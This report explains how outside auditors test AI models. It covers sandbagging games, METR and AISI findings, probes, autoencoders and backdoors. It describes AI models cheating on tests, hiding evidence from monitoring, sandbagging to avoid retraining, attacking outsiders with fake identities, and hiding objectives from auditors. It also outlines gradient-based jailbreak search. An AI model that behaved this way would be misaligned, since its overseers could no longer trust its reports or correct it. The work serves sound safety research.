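Logs could resolve some of these doubts by recording which model, instructions and filters handled each request. An auditor could then trace how Tarn produced a suspicious answer. But if Tarn can edit the logs, the auditor still has to trust the company. Logs are more useful if an independent system stores them as the requests arrive. It also helps if the auditor can check a sample of customers' requests, because even accurate logs of the audit would not show what customers receive.

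Whistleblowers can expose deception that no outside test would detect. A company that gives auditors special treatment usually needs several people to build and maintain the system, and any of them might report it. The public learned about Meta's Ad Library searches from internal documents. But an auditor cannot rely on a leak, which may come years later or never. Staff may also not know that a change is meant to deceive auditors. An engineer who writes a rule for sending certain accounts to another model may have been told that it is for a trusted customer.

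Legal penalties make deception riskier and may encourage staff to report it. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US over software that defeated emissions controls and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. But US law had already banned such software when the company installed it. A large fine deters a company much less if its managers think nobody will find out.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At each higher level, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

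## Can the model itself mislead the auditor?

Suppose Tarn treats the auditor like any other customer, and Heron fails all two hundred hacking tasks. Heron may lack the ability, the auditor may have run the test badly, or something about the test may have changed how Heron behaved.

### Four causes of a misleading score

Weak elicitation means the auditor failed to draw out what the model can do, perhaps because the prompt was unclear or the time limit too short. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score the model could have achieved. Cheating means getting a result by exploiting a bug in the test or breaking its rules. Evaluation awareness means the model recognizes that it is being tested, which distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Sandbagging means the model deliberately underperforms.

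| Cause | Usual effect | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Ability looks too low | Better prompts, better tools or more time raise the score |
| Cheating | Ability looks too high | Transcripts show a forbidden shortcut, and closing the loophole lowers the score |
| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour looks too good | Behaviour changes when the same situation looks less like a test |
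| Sandbagging | Ability looks too low | The reasoning text shows a plan to fail, or a tiny amount of training releases far more ability than it could have taught |

The causes can overlap. A model has to recognise a dangerous-capability test before it can selectively sandbag on it, although a model that recognises a test may still do its best. Weak elicitation and sandbagging are especially hard to tell apart, because both produce a low score that the auditor can raise with more effort.

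### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR summarises such results as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the 50% time horizon is ten hours, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

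OpenAI gave METR more access than an ordinary API account provides. METR could query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and read the model's raw chain of thought instead of a summary. It also received answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

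| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

How the tester counts cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten transcripts could therefore put the model's time horizon below, at or above 20 hours.

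METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and the resulting 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

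METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but METR, though well equipped, could establish little from its own measurements.

Other models cheat too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran five models 475 times each on hacking challenges. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time, so an auditor who relied on confessions would have missed most of the cheating.

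METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and told METR about internal incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But those incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether training had made it behave better or had taught it to avoid detection. METR says traditional pre-release tests cannot settle this, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An outsider would need to know, for instance, whether the developer had penalised incriminating reasoning during training, which would have encouraged the model to stop writing it down.

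### Five models, two of them sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors could detect hidden ability by setting two teams of three or four people against each other. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the team prove that they still had the ability. The other three hid nothing, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

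In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could inspect the models' internals but not train them. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed a sandbagger called Cedar, the only model it recommended deploying. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like those of a model that didn't know the answer. The same methods had mostly worked in a practice round, when the red team made little effort to hide anything.

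The blue team also had probes, simple classifiers used here to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. These did better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests. But they also raised false alarms over a harmless habit of using double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers to the test questions. Training on a single example raised Cedar's scores sharply and exposed it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the honest models, but it still accused the other two and dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, the second sandbagger. It judged two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

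The blue team ran out of time before trying the training method on the hacking test where Oak was underperforming. When Taylor and colleagues applied the method after the game, one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Examples from other kinds of test did not work, so an auditor has to train on the task in question.

However, the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. One example can show a model the expected format or a useful approach, so a higher score may only mean that the original test elicited the ability poorly. Size can also mislead auditors. The red team had padded Yew, an honest 8-billion-parameter model, with layers that did nothing, so it was less capable than its parameter count suggested. The blue team finished the game 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging.

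False alarms matter more if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models sandbag, and a test catches all 10 but flags 10% of the other 990. It will flag 109 models, 99 of them wrongly. An auditor who accused a company on that evidence alone would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

If the auditor only wants to know what Heron can do, the reason for the low score matters less. They can fine-tune Heron on a few correct examples and report the higher score. Fine-tuning needs Tarn's permission and at least one correct solution, which may not exist for attacks that human experts can't carry out. The evidence may also overstate how well the method works. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than models that hide ability for reasons of their own, and that ten models facing one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

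### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning text, ask the model directly or examine its activations, and these methods can give very different results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking challenges in which Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the 45% figure may overstate how often the model recognised the test while working.

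Models' awareness of being tested has risen as they have improved. Hobbhahn (2025), head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Reading a model's reasoning text misses some cases. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools for examining activations suggested that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down.

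Anthropic's more recent figures count only transcripts in which a model's internal activity appears to connect its recognition of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) quotes shares of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. A share of 43% would be much more worrying if recognizing the test stopped the model from doing something harmful than if it only made the model mention that it might be in a test.

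These percentages are not comparable with each other, and even rankings from a single method can be fragile. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models could tell evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. The choice of model used to produce the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements and could change how the tested models ranked. Questions that revealed awareness of being evaluated well in one model sometimes did little better than chance in another.

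Auditors can learn more by changing a model's awareness of being tested and observing how its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. Testers can also make tests more realistic. AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But future models may recognise tests that today's models do not, and Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should plan for models that understand their situation and reason strategically about it.

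### Did Mythos 5's successors improve?

In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the same incident and drew different lessons from the better behaviour of newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during AISI's hacking tests in July. In the worst run, it tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project and used fake identities to press the maintainers to accept it. They refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) adds that the instructions had mistakenly forbidden the intended solution.

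Anthropic replayed that run many times without real internet access. When replays started from early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so 0% to 13% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models were continuing work that Mythos 5 had started.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI built a broader test with 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider who had nothing to do with the task, and examined the reasoning of models that refrained.

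| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
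| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can have a low attack rate for reasons other than unwillingness to attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but its reasoning suggests that it held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in about three-quarters of its runs, so it might have attacked more often in longer runs.

The newer Claude models' reasons look better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment, because the newer models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. A model that recognises such a test may hold back and write that the attack would be harmful, whether or not it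 would do so in real use.

Test recognition alone could explain the whole improvement only if it were almost universal. Suppose a newer model would attack in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 does, but never attacks when it recognises an alignment test. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs, it would still attack in 6%. To reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, since models can recognise tests without saying so, but a mixture of better training and recognition seems more likely.

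Anthropic's other tests also point to some improvement. Its automated behavioural audit rated Mythos 5.1 as better aligned than Mythos 5, though slightly worse than Opus 5. In another set of simulations, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The 30% doesn't contradict AISI's figure of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, because the tests counted different actions in different situations. But anyone who had seen only AISI's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved. Both of Anthropic's comparisons could also have been affected by models recognising that they were being tested.

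A model can look worse than it is if it believes that everyone in a test is simulated, because it may then attack people it would leave alone in real life. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret.

An auditor can't simply dismiss such results, however, because Mythos 5 had also described the real people it attacked as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues had Mythos 5 resume its task from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, it continued the attack in all 25 attempts. Yet when the researchers gave it the same information and asked directly about the attack, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit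 instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model says that it is in a simulation.

The dispute about the newer models would be easier to settle if researchers suppressed the models' recognition of the test and reran the same scenarios. If the attacks returned, recognition had been holding them back; otherwise, better training would be a more convincing explanation. Records of how Anthropic trained the models could also help, but AISI says it lacked detailed information about that training.

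### Is deliberate sandbagging a real problem yet?

A sceptic could reasonably object that Cedar and Oak hid their abilities only because a red team had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have made the models harder to detect than ones that learned to do so by accident. They also think basic monitoring would probably catch current models that tried to sandbag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated them.

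In 2024, Apollo Research gave an arithmetic test to several released models that nobody had trained to sandbag, along with a document describing what would happen to them afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the document gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when the document said that a high score would lead to retraining that removed its arithmetic ability. So models can sandbag without special training, but the researchers had supplied both the motive and the opportunity. This is much weaker evidence than a model hiding a dangerous ability during a normal audit would be, and no public case of that kind is known.

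METR and AISI found models breaking rules to get higher scores, not the lower scores that sandbagging would produce. That behavior fits with training that rewards success. But a model might respond differently to a test of dangerous abilities than to an ordinary programming task, so cheating to score higher doesn't rule out sandbagging.

The absence of known cases is also limited reassurance, because a model that sandbags successfully looks like one that lacks the ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. Mythos Preview's unspoken suspicions show that this text can omit something important, and future models may not reason in readable text at all.

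The sceptic is therefore right that deliberate sandbagging is not the most likely explanation for a low score today. If Heron fails the hacking tasks, the auditor should first suspect weak elicitation. But training Heron on a few correct solutions would be a useful check for either problem, so the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which one is present. If Heron behaves unusually well, the auditor should find out whether it recognised the test, because released models already do this often. An ordinary API account rarely allows this training or experiments on a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, for this reason.

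## What does access to weights and activations add?

Suppose Tarn keeps Heron's weights on its own servers but lets the auditor run any analysis on them. The auditor can then compute gradients, fine-tune the model and read its activations, each of which can reveal something that Heron's answers do not. But the benefit varies widely between questions, and in some experiments better prompting has helped auditors more than inspecting the model's internals.

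### Gradients

An auditor testing Heron's safeguards might look for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, makes Heron comply. If the string is 20 tokens long and Heron's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change a single token. With only an API, the auditor would need a query to test each change. At a cent a query, finding the best single change would cost $20,000, and a working jailbreak may take hundreds of changes.

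With gradients, one calculation gives an estimate for all 2 million. Heron represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The auditor chooses a target, such as a reply that begins with "Sure", and computes how Heron's loss on that target would respond to a small shift in each number. Swapping one token for another then changes the loss by approximately

g · (new − old)

where g is the gradient at that position, "new" and "old" are the two tokens' embeddings, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The estimate is rough, because gradients describe small shifts and a swap is a large jump. So the auditor runs Heron on a few hundred of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

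In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an attack of this kind that produced near-gibberish strings that got open models to answer harmful requests. Casper and colleagues say that white-box attacks find unusual failures more reliably and efficiently than black-box ones. An auditor with white-box access can also alter the activations directly, without searching for an input that would produce the change. If Heron withstands that, the auditor has more reason for confidence, because a real attacker controls only the input.

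A failure that can be found only with gradients can still be dangerous even though Tarn's customers don't have the weights, although a gradient attack doesn't show much about how often ordinary users will see the failure. The strings that Zou and colleagues developed on open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, so attackers don't always need the weights of the model they are attacking. An auditor with only an API can use attacks from open models in the same way.

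Gradients can also help explain an ordinary decision. An auditor can use them to see how sensitive a job application's score is to every part of the application at once, instead of changing one detail at a time.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to weights and activations helps, using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each rule used between one and four of the ten facts in each case. Some models were also trained to explain their decisions honestly, some were trained to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

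| Training in explanations | Accuracy from ten decisions alone | With the model's explanations | With the best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Honest | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

When a model's explanations of its decisions are truthful, asking for them works at least as well as inspecting its internals. Gradients are more useful when the explanations are missing or false, though the gain is modest. They helped the auditing agent more with identifying the facts that mattered than with predicting decisions, because it still had to work out the exact cut-offs. Other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools mostly showed which facts a case contained, whereas gradients showed what the model did with them. The models tested had only 2 billion parameters and followed simple rules,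 so real audits are probably harder.

### Fine-tuning

A model that can't write attack code may give the same answers as one that can but won't. Auditors can tell them apart by fine-tuning the model with too little training to teach the skill. If it then writes attack code, it already had the ability. The auditors in the sandbagging game exposed Cedar this way.

The inference is strongest when the training examples have nothing to do with the ability. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues studied models that other researchers had put through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. For one leading unlearning method, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples could not have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning, though an auditor who had only asked the model questions would have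 thought it was gone.

When the training examples are relevant to the skill being tested, the auditor needs a comparison to judge whether the model learned the skill from them or already had it. Suppose Heron fails all 200 hacking tasks, then solves 60 after training on 20 pieces of attack code. If an early checkpoint of Heron with no exposure to hacking solves 50 after the same training, Heron probably learned most of the skill from the examples. If the checkpoint solves only 2, Heron probably had the skill already.

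The fine-tuned Heron is not the product Tarn sells, but others could do what the auditor did if Tarn lets customers fine-tune Heron or if somebody steals the weights. Even if neither happens, the result shows that Tarn's safety claim rests on refusals and filters, not on Heron lacking the ability. A failure to raise the score is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have chosen poor examples for the fine-tuning.

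### Activations

The simplest way to use activations is to train a probe. To detect lies, for example, the auditor collects honest replies and lies, and records the activations in one layer as Heron produces each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the reply is a lie. Training adjusts the probe's weights until lies score high and honest replies score low. The auditor can then score new replies, including ones whose truth is hard to check.

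A probe detects only what the auditor trained it to detect. Other tools are meant to list whatever the activations represent, which could reveal a problem nobody had thought of. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into a small number of features from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature, for example "criticism of government regulation", by looking at the text that activates it.

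*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning activations into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

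Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, but the outputs didn't show where to look for the cause. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

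The tool has also revealed possible motives. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer, then removed the evidence. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

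But the descriptions can be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, the description might say that the text names a particular king when it doesn't. This can happen because the training method does not penalise false details if the activation can still be rebuilt, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which researchers started the training with implausible descriptions. The tool rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

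Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence. In one test, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then converted both versions back into activations and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the description captured a real plan, at least in part. An auditor can treat such descriptions as leads and then check them, as the researchers did with the Russian replies.

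### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known test of what auditors gain from deeper access. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases. It also began to exploit others it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it to conceal that aim. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that asking the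 model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The teams did not know how the model had been trained. Three teams received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only API access and did not find the objective.

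This result is suggestive, but a single failure can't establish that the API was the reason. If access made no difference and one team failed at random, the API team still had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The teams may also have differed in skill. And because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. The training data included documents about the biases that the model exploited, so a team could have found the answer by searching the text, without looking inside the model.

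Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents the same kind of task and found that agents with descriptions of the activations did better than agents without them. Some succeeded without the training data. Access to the model's internals can therefore be enough to expose this objective.

A more flexible API might have been enough too. Marks and colleagues also tried making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information that the model has learned to hide when acting as the assistant. This doesn't require access to the weights, but the auditor has to control the hidden markers that show whose turn it is, which chat APIs usually add automatically.

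### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked how much access matters compared with data and computing power, which an auditor might also lack. They simulated three kinds of audit by training a probe for each and varying what the probe received.

| | Fairness | Falsified responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | The gap between two groups' average predictions | Whether the reported answer really belongs to the input that the auditor sent | Whether the model lied |
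| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, log-probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

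Access to the model's internals barely improved fairness estimates, reducing the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, or one to three percentage points. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. If Tarn answers honestly, an auditor of its loan model should ask for more applications before asking for the weights.

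If Tarn may be falsifying its answers, the priorities change. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. These gains brought the average AUROC to roughly 0.69, which is much better than chance but far from reliable. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

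The method detects mismatches between the input and the model's activations. It might not catch Tarn running a different, fairer model on the correct application, because the activations would match the input.

Both tasks used synthetic data and tiny classifiers with five numeric inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters. The experiments show that the value of access depends on the question, but they are a poor guide to how much access would help with a model like Heron.

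The lie-detection task used real language models. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

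The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. In negotiations over access, Tarn could therefore offer the auditor most of the benefit by sharing activations from a single layer. But the models differed. The AUROC from the reply text alone was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping and for which more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers.

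The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In one new kind, the model falsely denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest reply, fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. On the hardest kind, in which models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they normally gave, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse.

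Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to deceive. An auditor of Heron would be looking for lies nobody had asked for, so a score of 0.99 on instructed lies would be little reassurance. The auditor could first test the probe on several other kinds of lie, but would still not know which kind Heron might tell.

### Do these tools beat better prompting?

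Access to a model's internals is most valuable if it reveals things an auditor could not have found by asking better questions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench*, using much larger models than those in *Pando*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct.

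The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with the three best tools, none of which needed the weights. These tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, then made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message or start its reply with chosen words.

White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the models trained most strongly against confessing, the tools made the auditing agent slightly worse on average. With the hardest models to audit, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

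A useful white-box tool may still not be necessary. Some models were secretly hostile to AI regulation, and for one of them, an agent using ordinary chat exposed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features related to regulation, asked the model about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. With two of the better prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

This is good evidence that auditors should try hard with prompts before relying on interpretability. But the best prompting tools needed more control over the model's input than most chat APIs allow, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary account is enough. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a weak investigator by the standards of late 2026. When it investigated a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder gave it features about competitive programming, but it asked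 generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have gained more from the same information.

Prompting can also fail completely. Lamerton and Roger trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. They behaved normally otherwise. Five standard prompting methods never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box tools on these models, so it is unknown whether access to the weights would have helped.

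Audit results depend strongly on how well the test model hides its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily test models put their planted bias into words and how often black-box audits found it. Audits can work well when models hide nothing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent flagged three models that openly sabotaged Anthropic but neither of two harmless models.

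All these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted, which may make activation tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Claude did no better with any of three activation tools than when it only read the conversation.

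The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But the natural language autoencoder's output identified that part of the prompt as the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a topic unrelated to the prompt. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt itself, so nothing looks out of place. The researchers also doubt that the published successes credited to natural language autoencoders required the tool. In all four cases they examined, including the Russian replies, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

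Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, because editing the prompt or the activations would have come close to running the experiment itself. A real auditor has no such restriction and could often settle the question by changing the prompt, which requires only an API. Activation tools matter most when no change to the prompt gives a clear answer, such as when an auditor wants to know whether Heron behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. But in those cases it is also hardest to check whether the tool is right.

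Bazzani and Mossing give another reason not to credit a tool too quickly. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge things such as the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, so the activations held information that the model could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than both with only the essay. A stronger model may therefore be able to infer some of what a small model's activations reveal without access to them.

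### Backdoors that even the weights may not reveal

There is also a theoretical limit to what auditors can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can plant backdoors that an auditor has no practical way to find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company can then secretly sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps to the last few digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

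One version of the backdoor works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer adds a component that changes the answer if certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Even with millions of test queries, an auditor with only API access would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and cryptographers believe forgery is infeasible for a well-designed scheme.

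This proof assumes that the auditor can't see inside the model. An auditor with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such a backdoor can survive further training, so fine-tuning may not remove it.

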